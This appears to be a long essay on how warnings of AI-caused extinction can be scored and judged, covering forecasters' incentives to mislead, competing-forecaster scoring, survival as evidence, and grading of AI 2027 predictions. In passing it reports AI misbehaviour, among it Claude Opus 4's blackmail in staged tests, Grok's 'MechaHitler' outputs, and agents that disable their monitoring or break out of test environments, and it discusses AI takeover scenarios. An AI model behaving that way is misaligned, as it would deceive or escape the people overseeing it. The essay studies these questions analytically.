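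The same trick could be disastrous in a forecast about AI. Suppose the risk of extinction is 95% without a halt and 40% with one, and leaders choose whichever option has the lower announced risk. If the forecaster tells the truth, they halt and she expects a penalty of 0.24. If she claims that a halt would carry a 99% risk, they carry on and everyone probably dies, but she expects a penalty of only 0.05 because her false forecast about the halt is never scored.

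She may even score better by lying about the risk of the option that leaders choose. Suppose that the risk is 40% without a halt and 5% with one, but leaders will halt only if she promises that a halt is perfectly safe. If she tells the truth, they don't halt, and her expected penalty is 0.24. If she falsely promises a 0% risk, they halt, and her expected penalty falls to 0.05.

Theorem 2 of Boeken and colleagues extends this problem to any classical scoring rule, meaning one that uses only the forecast and the outcome, if a slightly false forecast of a predictable event can score better than the truth about an unpredictable one. The Brier score is such a rule. Unless the grader knows something about how leaders will react, no such rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is correct, even for the option they choose. This is true even if the forecast affects the risk only through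 the leaders' choice, and whether they react predictably or partly at random. Scoring can still favour the truth in some cases. If the risk is 80% without a halt and 5% with one, and leaders choose whichever option is forecast to be safer, a truthful forecast scores better than one that steers them away from a halt.

One of the two proposed solutions removes unpredictability from the grade. The grader compares the forecast with how often the event happened under each condition, then subtracts an estimate of how much of the difference is due to chance. This requires at least two observations under every condition, because chance variation can't be estimated from a single observation. For human extinction, there will be only one observation, under whichever condition comes about.

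The other solution applies if leaders choose the option that the forecast suggests is best for them. The grader then rewards the forecaster for how well things turn out for the leaders, with a small bonus for accuracy. Someone who warns about extinction already has the main incentive this creates, since she will live or die with everyone else. She has no reason to mislead leaders who share her goals and act on her forecasts, but she is tempted to exaggerate when she expects them to ignore the danger or to value profits more than she does.

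Decision-makers could also choose partly at random, as Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. A government would then have to commit to sometimes rejecting a halt it thought necessary. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and grade each one by her score minus the average of the others' scores. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering leaders towards a predictable option, because doing so improves her rivals' scores by the same amount.

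In the earlier example, the risk is 95% without a halt and 40% with one. Under Hudson's main decision rule, leaders take the most favourable forecast for each option, then choose the option that looks better. If both forecasters falsely give a halt a 99% risk, leaders carry on and each forecaster scores zero relative to the other. But either could do better by announcing the true 40%. Leaders would then halt, and her expected penalty would be 0.24 while her rival's would be 0.59. Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only her own forecast (an equilibrium), all of them tell the truth about the best option and leaders choose it. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can guarantee that result.

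The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In the debate about AI extinction, forecasters disagree by factors of a hundred or more, and a government that followed the most favourable forecast for each option would be trusting the most optimistic forecaster. Hudson shows that leaders can use the average instead when there are two forecasters, but this still assumes that both know the true probabilities. Forecasters also gain nothing by being honest about options that leaders reject, although a rival could exploit a very large error.

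Hudson tested the idea by training AI models to make predictions in a simulated world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and their forecasts for the other actions became less accurate. Models trained under zero-sum scoring became more accurate for every action, and the decision-maker did better. Hudson calls this a toy environment and wants to see the method tested on real data.

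### What extinction adds

Astronomers and doctors can test their forecasts many times, but extinction can happen only once. If humanity survives to the deadline, a forecaster who announced a 40% risk of extinction gets a Brier penalty of 0.16, whether the real risk was 1% or 70%. One score is very little evidence of her skill, though survival can still be evidence about the risk.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports a worry that this could bias forecasters downwards, since nobody can pay or congratulate them after the world ends. With the Brier score, a forecaster who announces a risk of p, believes the risk is q, and expects a penalty only if people survive has an expected penalty of (1 − q)p². This is zero when she announces 0%, however high she thinks the risk is. Under the response function in the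 main example, announcing 0% also leaves the risk at 60%, its highest possible level.

Most forecasters also care more about staying alive than about any score. Suppose a sponsor fines the forecaster £1 million per unit of Brier penalty. In the main example, announcing 100% instead of the accurate 40% would raise her expected fine by £660,000, but it would cut the risk of death from 40% to 10% for her and everyone else. If she believed the response function was right, she would probably pay. Hudson's competition would not stop her either, because it removes only the incentive to steer that comes from the score. A grader therefore has to rely on her commitment to honesty, or on the threat of losing influence if people caught her exaggerating.

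### Cancelled questions and policy markets

Forecasting sites score a conditional forecast only if its condition is met. A site might ask whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040 if governments agree to a halt by 2030, and ask the same question for the case without a halt. In 2030, the site cancels the question whose condition has failed, and nobody gains or loses points on it. This measures how well people forecast in the circumstances that arise. But if a warning leads to a halt, the site cancels the question the warning was about, which is what would have happened without a halt.

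The two forecasts also don't show the effect of a halt, because leaders may agree to halt only when the danger is greatest, as in the earlier example of the accident. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in forecasts about Covid-19 mask rules and suggests asking what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and nothing else changed. This separates the policy's effect from the circumstances that lead governments to adopt it, but nobody can check the answer if the government doesn't introduce the policy.

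A decision market rewards forecasters through trading instead of points. Traders buy contracts that pay out if things go well under a particular policy, and they get their money back if leaders choose a different one. Leaders use the prices to choose a policy. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when each trader has little weight, the market's equilibrium forecasts are close to accurate even if they affect the outcome. A trader with enough money to move prices might still try to steer the decision.

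Prediction market prices don't reliably measure the risk of extinction. Suppose a contract pays £1 in 2040 if humanity still exists. A buyer would value it about as highly as a safe bond that pays £1 in 2040, because money from either is useless if everyone is dead. The price would therefore be about the same whether the risk of extinction was 1% or 60%. A contract that paid out only after extinction would be worthless. Traders could bet on lesser events, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, but the price would measure only the chance of an escape, and someone would still have to estimate how likely an escape was to kill everyone.

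### Scoring forecasters against one another

Another solution is to score forecasters on something that researchers can know soon. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and short-term events are unreliable guides to long-term outcomes. It recommends also grading forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements.

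Karger and colleagues call their method reciprocal scoring. They divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for being close to the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to be careful and well informed, her best way to predict its median is to estimate the true answer. Scores do not depend on what happens, so the method can cover extinction and even policies that nobody adopts. A forecaster also cannot improve her score by changing the real risk, unless the other group sees her forecast or reacts to the change.

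But people can also agree without making an effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all forecast the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any work, and none would gain by giving a different answer. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the research, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number, they have a reason to do the research too.

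In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told one group that prizes would depend on the Brier score, and another that prizes would depend on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of experts, a method called reciprocal scoring. They told a third group that winners would be chosen at random. On the main measure, the reciprocal scoring group was as accurate as the Brier group, and both were more accurate than the third group. On a second measure, which used participants' whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier group. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to forecast well over a few weeks on questions where information is easy to find, but it did not test forecasts of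 an unprecedented event decades away.

Their second study shows how forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records estimated how many American lives various Covid-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and the real total was almost three times that by the end of September. An error that both teams share does not worsen anyone's reciprocal score. Later research supported some of the policy rankings, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

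Reciprocal scoring also discourages a forecaster from reporting what she alone knows or believes. Suppose she thinks the risk of extinction is 50% and expects the other group's median to be 2%. She maximises her score by answering 2%, even if she is right. After the Covid-19 study, seven of the 19 people who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the difference was small on average. A tournament can preserve minority views by asking each person for her own forecast as well as her prediction of the other group's median, but reciprocal scoring grades only the prediction.

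The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the method alongside several others. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran it in 2022 with 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term questions, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics. Astral Codex Ten explains that most of the prize money went to participants who persuaded others with good arguments, correctly forecast smaller events that might lead to extinction, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, or accurately guessed what other people would forecast. These prizes could be paid out if humanity survived, but none directly rewarded an accurate probability of extinction.

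By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on them overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute also reported no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk. Accuracy on short-term questions therefore gave no reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists about extinction.

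## Judging a warning when the catastrophe does not come

Suppose people are alive in 2040 and want to know whether today's warnings about AI were right. They could have survived in three ways: governments enforced a halt, someone built a superintelligence that left people alive, or something unrelated to the warnings, such as AI methods no longer improving, kept anyone from building one.

### What survival is evidence for

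An observer thinks two hypotheses about building a superintelligence with present methods are equally likely. On the pessimistic hypothesis, the superintelligence would kill everyone with probability 90%. On the optimistic hypothesis, the probability is 10%. If someone built a superintelligence in each of 1,000 worlds like hers, with each hypothesis true in 500 of them, people would survive in 50 of the pessimistic worlds and 450 of the optimistic ones. If she is alive afterwards, she should therefore put the probability of the pessimistic hypothesis at 50 out of 500, or 10%.

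If governments enforce a halt in all 1,000 worlds, people survive in all of them. Half of the survivors live in pessimistic worlds, so the observer should stay at 50%. She should also stay there if AI methods stop improving, though she would then learn something about how well the forecasters predict timing. Soares thought superintelligence would probably arrive within twenty years. If companies tried freely until 2045 and failed to build it, he would have been wrong about that, but the claim that superintelligence kills everyone would remain untested.

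A critic who argues in 2040 that the pessimists were wrong because everyone is still here has left out the most important fact, which is whether anyone built a superintelligence. Suppose he knew only that people had survived, and thought there had been a 70% chance that someone would build one. He would lower his probability for the pessimistic hypothesis from 50% to 28%. That is too low if development was halted and too high if a superintelligence was built.

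Three complications could change these figures. First, a halt may be evidence of danger. If governments are three times as likely to halt when AI is dangerous, because dangerous AI causes frightening accidents, a halt should raise the observer's probability that AI is dangerous from 50% to 75%. Second, recent survival is weaker evidence. If half of the deaths would come more than five years after the AI is built, someone who has survived for five years should put the probability at 37%, not 10%. Third, the builders may have used new methods, in which case their success would be little evidence about the safety of present ones.

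### The objection that survivors only ever observe survival

One might conclude that survival tells survivors nothing, since anyone who looks will find people alive whichever hypothesis is true. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. The astronomer Arthur Eddington gave the example of a fisherman whose net has two-inch holes. He catches no fish shorter than two inches, but this is not evidence that the sea contains none.

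In a well-known reply, the philosopher John Leslie imagines fifty marksmen who fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

The comparison with the net also fails. The net would bring up large fish whether or not the sea held small ones, but a superintelligence would leave nobody alive in 450 of the 500 pessimistic worlds. If all the survivors put their chance of being in a pessimistic world at 50%, they would be badly wrong as a group, since only one in ten of them is in one. The observer could also do the calculation in 2030 and decide to move to 10% if she is alive after someone has built a superintelligence. Being alive later would give her no reason to change that decision.

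The objection is stronger if the observer would have existed somewhere in any case. If the universe contains very many civilisations, some will probably survive superintelligence on either hypothesis, so learning that one did is little evidence for either. Whether a survivor should reason this way about her own civilisation is disputed, but most people asking about AI in 2040 will want to know about their own.

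The warner's position is still unfair in one respect. In the 500 worlds where everyone dies, the right estimate for the pessimistic hypothesis would be 90%, but nobody is alive to make it. Anyone who grades her after a superintelligence has appeared will have survived it, which is evidence against her. The survivors are right to count this evidence, because most of them do live in the safer worlds.

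### The charge that the warnings are unfalsifiable

A more common complaint is that no evidence could count against the warnings. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, say this of Yudkowsky and Soares's warnings. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory that also makes predictions about earlier, weaker systems. They argue that without such predictions the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" and closer to theology than to science.

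Barnett and colleagues find the same problem in how Yudkowsky and Soares treat existing AI. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly aims, because companies trained the systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

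Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily companies would make them behave, yet always concluded afterwards that their theory fitted the facts. Part of this complaint is that they were wrong, which is different from their theory being untestable. If the theory implied that today's systems would plot against people, and they do not, then it has failed a test. Both complaints can be true only if the theory was too vague to fail, or if its defenders changed what it implied. Barnett and colleagues do not say which happened.

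One answer to the charge of unfalsifiability is that the thesis can be tested, but that the test is too dangerous to run. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues more generally that even indirect ways of gathering evidence typically require building powerful AI, which raises the risk if the risk is real, and so calls for theoretical work as well. This is a good reason for not having a decisive experiment, but it does not justify being 99% sure that superintelligence would cause extinction, or equally sure that it would be safe.

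Another answer is that today's good behaviour is weak evidence against the warnings. A LessWrong user who signs as S.K. replied to the essay that no known model could survive without people or take over. A model that wanted to destroy humanity would therefore gain nothing by trying now. If an observer starts with even odds, and today's good behaviour has a probability of 95% on the pessimistic hypothesis and 99% on the optimistic one, seeing it lowers her confidence in the pessimistic hypothesis only from 50% to 49%. If the pessimistic figure were 50% instead of 95%, her confidence would fall to 34%. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how likely today's good behaviour would be if the pessimists were right, and neither has stated a figure.

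A warner has to count the evidence against her theory as well as the evidence for it, even when it is weak. The online supplement to the book lists misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares say looks just like what their theory predicts, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". If such behaviour makes the theory more probable, its absence would have made the theory less probable, though not necessarily by the same amount. For example, if a pessimist gives blackmail a 20% chance and an optimist gives it 5%, an observer who thinks each is equally likely to be right would become 80% confident in the pessimist after seeing blackmail, but would drop only to 46% after not seeing it.

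Both sides also claim some of the same cases. Barnett and colleagues say the listed behaviour is distinctly human, not "alien" as the theory requires, since Hitler was a person. S.K. answers that several models have developed an obsession with spirals, which nobody has explained. Nobody had said beforehand what would count as alien, so these cases cannot settle much.

Defenders of the warnings reply that the charge also applies to optimists. Someone who expects AI to become extremely capable and remain friendly may predict the same next few years as someone who expects it to become extremely capable and kill everyone, so if those years cannot refute the pessimist, they cannot refute the optimist either. This is a good reply when both theorists have committed themselves to some prediction, but it does not help a theorist who would have accepted any behaviour from AI as what he expected.

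The main disagreement is over whether useful evidence will arrive in time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers will get only one try, because they can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone before relying on them for AI that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems resemble Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but cannot easily take over the world. During that period, people could find and fix problems and learn whether the pessimists were right. S.K. points to *AI 2027*, in which a company improves one model after another and misses the growing danger because researchers can no longer read the models' reasoning. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but people can check whether they can still read models' reasoning as AI develops.

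Stating a warning as a probability does not remove the difficulty. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could repeat his calculation, but nobody can do so for p(doom) because there are no records of past superintelligences. Forecasts of other one-off events, such as whether a new treaty will last, also lack such records, yet people find some of them useful. The missing records are a reason to trust p(doom) much less than a death rate, but not to call it meaningless.

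Critics can also misstate a warning in a way that makes it easier to refute. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compared each step of the extinction argument with events from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that extinction remained "a speculative hypothesis". He describes *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But the book's thesis has no deadline, and people keep control in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. Anyone who used his summary to judge the two works in 2035 would be testing claims that neither contains.

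### When the announcement spoils the test

Announcing a prediction can make it a poor test of the theory behind it, even if the prediction is perfectly testable. Kopec first considers a prediction whose announcement is sure to change the outcome. The outcome is then the same whether the theory is true or false, so it is not evidence either way. A warning certain to bring about a successful halt would be like this.

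If the announcement only changes the probabilities, the evidence can shift in any direction. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, choosing between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesises that A will vote for X, and she predicts that X will win. If she doesn't announce her prediction, all three voters toss coins. X then has a three in four chance of winning if A votes for X and a one in four chance if A votes for Y, so a win for X favours her hypothesis by three to one.

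Now suppose she announces the prediction and it persuades B to vote for X. X is certain to win if her hypothesis is true and has an even chance if it is false, so a win supports it by only two to one. In another version, A tosses first and tells the others, who both vote for X if A does not. X is certain to win if the hypothesis is false, so a win counts against it. In a third version, B and C copy A if A votes for X and toss coins otherwise, so a win supports the hypothesis more strongly, by four to one.

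Warnings about AI could have any of these effects. The table shows how much survival alone should change the estimate of the observer who began at 50%, depending on how people react to the warning.

| Reaction to the warning | Chance of survival, pessimistic hypothesis | Chance of survival, optimistic hypothesis | Belief in the pessimistic hypothesis after survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and someone builds a superintelligence | 10% | 90% | 10% |
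| An 80% chance of a halt on either hypothesis | 82% | 98% | 46% |
| A certain halt | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Inspectors who stop 95% of dangerous projects and no safe ones | 95.5% | 90% | 51% |
| A race in which builders take less care with dangerous systems | 5% | 90% | 5% |

If the inspectors are good, survival slightly favors the pessimistic hypothesis over the optimistic one. The observer would learn far more by finding out whether the inspectors had stopped anything, since they do so only if the pessimistic hypothesis is true. Kopec concludes that how to interpret an outcome depends on the details of the case. People judging AI warnings in 2040 would therefore need to know how governments and companies had reacted, as well as that humanity had survived.

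### When every survival counts as a success

A warner may be tempted to claim credit no matter why the catastrophe did not come. She can say that governments halted AI development because they listened to her, that a superintelligence proved harmless because its builders took her advice, or that progress stalled perhaps because she frightened away investors. Any alarmist, including one who was simply wrong, can invoke Jonas's plea not to mock alarmists whose warnings worked.

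A warning can reasonably be judged a self-defeating prophecy if the catastrophe was coming, people acted on the prediction, and their action prevented it. A warning does not meet these conditions if the catastrophe failed to come because AI progress stalled for technical reasons.

If someone builds a superintelligence and people survive, a person who warned of extinction deserves credit only if the builders took precautions because of her warning and those precautions are why people survived. The builders might be able to show that the precautions mattered if a weaker version of the system had misbehaved without them in a sealed test.

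A halt to AI development is the most favourable case for the person who gave the warning, but even then some conditions are harder to check than others. Historians could investigate whether officials acted because of the warning by reading minutes and drafts and working out the order of events. The pauses of 2026 suggest that this would be hard, because the warnings and the incidents came at the same time. It would be even harder to establish whether the catastrophe would have happened without the warning, since the halt does not help answer that question.

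So she can claim credit only as a probability. Suppose historians agree that the warning led to the halt, but think there was a 40% chance that governments would have halted anyway after some accident. Without any halt, there was a 70% chance that someone would have built a superintelligence by 2040. An observer who is still undecided between the two hypotheses puts the chance that it would have killed everyone at 50%. The chance that the warning saved humanity is then

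0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%.

With 8.3 billion people alive, that is about 1.7 billion lives saved on average, but there is a 79% chance that her book prevented nothing. Someone sure of the pessimistic hypothesis would put the chance that it prevented the catastrophe at 38%, and someone sure of the optimistic one would put it at 4%, so people who disagreed about AI before the halt would still disagree about how much the warning achieved.

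### How other fields credit a heeded warning

Epidemiologists, climate scientists and doctors also make forecasts that people act on, and they have ways to tell a bad forecast from one that didn't come true because people heeded it.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, asked several teams what would happen if certain conditions held. In most rounds it set out four scenarios by combining two levels of each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less infectious variant. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first checked how well the scenarios matched what happened. They then graded the projections only for the weeks and scenarios that had stayed close to reality, so that teams were not marked down when events departed from the conditions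 they had been given.

The scenarios behind these projections stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant made them out of date, and only 31% of the combinations of week and scenario were close enough to grade. The combined projections were also overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true number of cases 95% of the time did so 79% of the time, compared with only about 40% for the typical individual model.

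The most awkward result for AI warnings concerns public health measures such as distancing. In three of the rounds, one of the two factors was how strictly people would follow such measures, and Howerton and colleagues could not assess whether reality had fallen within the assumed range. This factor is the most like a halt. After a halt, the forecast for the case without one would also go ungraded, as such forecasts do on forecasting sites. The two-step approach still applies to smaller forecasts. Someone who predicts how often AI agents will break out of their test environments at a given level of security should not be marked down if companies choose a different level.

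Climate scientists have a way to learn something even when the assumed conditions did not occur. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, examined 17 projections from models published since 1970. They did not rerun the old models with actual emissions. Instead they compared how much warming each model projected for a given increase in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap. To express the result as warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, they multiplied by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing such a doubling causes:

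implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

Suppose a model projected 1°C of warming from a forcing increase of 2 watts per square metre, but countries cut emissions, forcing rose by only 1 watt per square metre, and the planet warmed by 0.5°C. In both the projection and reality, the planet warmed by 0.5°C for each watt per square metre, or 1.85°C for a doubling of CO2. The model got the physics right, and its projection was too high because countries cut emissions.

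Of the 17 projections, 10 were consistent with observations on temperature alone, and 14 were once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for forcing. The correction can also count against a forecaster. One projection from 1970 matched the temperature record because two errors cancelled out, but it failed after the correction. Its model was too sensitive and left out every gas except carbon dioxide.

The method works for climate because warming is roughly proportional to forcing, and forcing kept rising, so there was always some warming to measure. If AI development halted, there would be nothing comparable to measure for extinction, since the forecast concerns a system that nobody would have built. But a warner could similarly tie her predictions to how capable AI is instead of to a date. For example, she could predict that agents able to do a month's work alone will try to disable their monitoring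 in one test out of twenty. A slowdown would delay the test of that prediction, but it could still be run once such agents existed.

When doctors treat the patients they think are most at risk, the treatment can make an accurate prediction look wrong. Suppose a doctor estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 20% chance of a heart attack within ten years, and she puts them all on a drug. Only 150 have a heart attack, not the 200 she predicted. If trials have shown that the drug cuts the risk by a quarter, then about 200 would have had one without it, and her estimate was right. This correction depends on trials in which researchers randomly gave patients either the drug or a placebo. Nobody can run such a trial for human extinction. AI companies can test a model with and without a particular safeguard, as Anthropic did when it compared blackmail rates before and after new training. But such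 a test measures the safeguard's effect on one behaviour in a staged setting, and is much weaker evidence about its effect on a superintelligence.

### Claims that people can grade now

Since none of these methods can grade a forecast of extinction after a halt, the best available evidence comes from what forecasters said about the years before it. *AI 2027* has the most detailed public record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the team behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, compares the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means the two match, and 0.5 means real progress is half as fast.

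The team estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. It had expected the best AI to score 85% on a standard coding test by the middle of 2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The team judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on pace.

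The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the team averaged over categories instead. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on whether it is compared with the team's own model or with a graph the team published that contained an error. The team explained these choices and chose a less flattering summary than the alternative, but it was still judging its own predictions. One reader objected that it had never said what "frequently" meant in its claim that companies would update their models frequently.

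The grades have also changed direction within a year. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo's team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up AI research as much as in the scenario, five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. They relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the boldest of the team's forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up at under 4%. On this point, the scenario was more accurate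 than the model that the same people had built to replace it.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes in real work are far shorter than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap is widening. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had been much too slow, AI experts somewhat too slow, and the heads of AI companies only a little too fast. Both findings could hold if AI has improved faster on tests than most people expected, but more slowly in real work than the boldest forecasters predicted.

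All of this concerns how soon someone might build a superintelligence, and has little bearing on whether it would kill everyone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that forecasters can agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean, citing Lifland and Mechanize as an example. Perfect grades on benchmarks would therefore not settle the dispute between Mechanize and the pessimists. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong thought that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

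Forecasters can make gradable claims about alignment, but they have to define the incidents carefully. *AI 2027* made one prediction about misbehaviour in 2025, which was that public incidents would be less extreme than in 2023 and 2024, when a Google chatbot told a user to die. After Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, the team could not decide whether the prediction had failed, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted, and users had partly provoked Grok.

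Sceptics need to do the same. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blog post by someone who thinks *AI 2027* is far off, predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". This is a fair commitment to make in public, but some people would say that the break-in at Hugging Face has already refuted the first part, and others would say that the break-in was not scary enough to count.

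*Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided or too early to judge, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that many people avoid writing scenarios because nobody can later criticise them for what they never wrote.

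One dated warning will soon come due. In November 2026, according to Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Christiano said that AI might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. If nothing has happened by the end of 2027, some will say that he was wrong and others that companies listened, and "might" leaves room for both. A warner who wants a fairer hearing could write down the following before anyone reacts:

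1. The event and the deadline, including whether permanent collapse or the loss of control counts, or only extinction.
2. The risk with a halt and without one, and what would qualify as a halt or as "present methods".
3. What she expects weaker AI to do first, at which level of capability and with what probability, especially where her opponents expect something else.
4. Which observations would lower her estimate, by how much, and how many years of living alongside a superintelligence would change her mind.
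5. What governments or companies would have to do, and on what evidence, before she claimed that her warning had worked, and in which cases she would admit that it had made no difference.
6. Who will do the grading, preferably someone who does not share her view.
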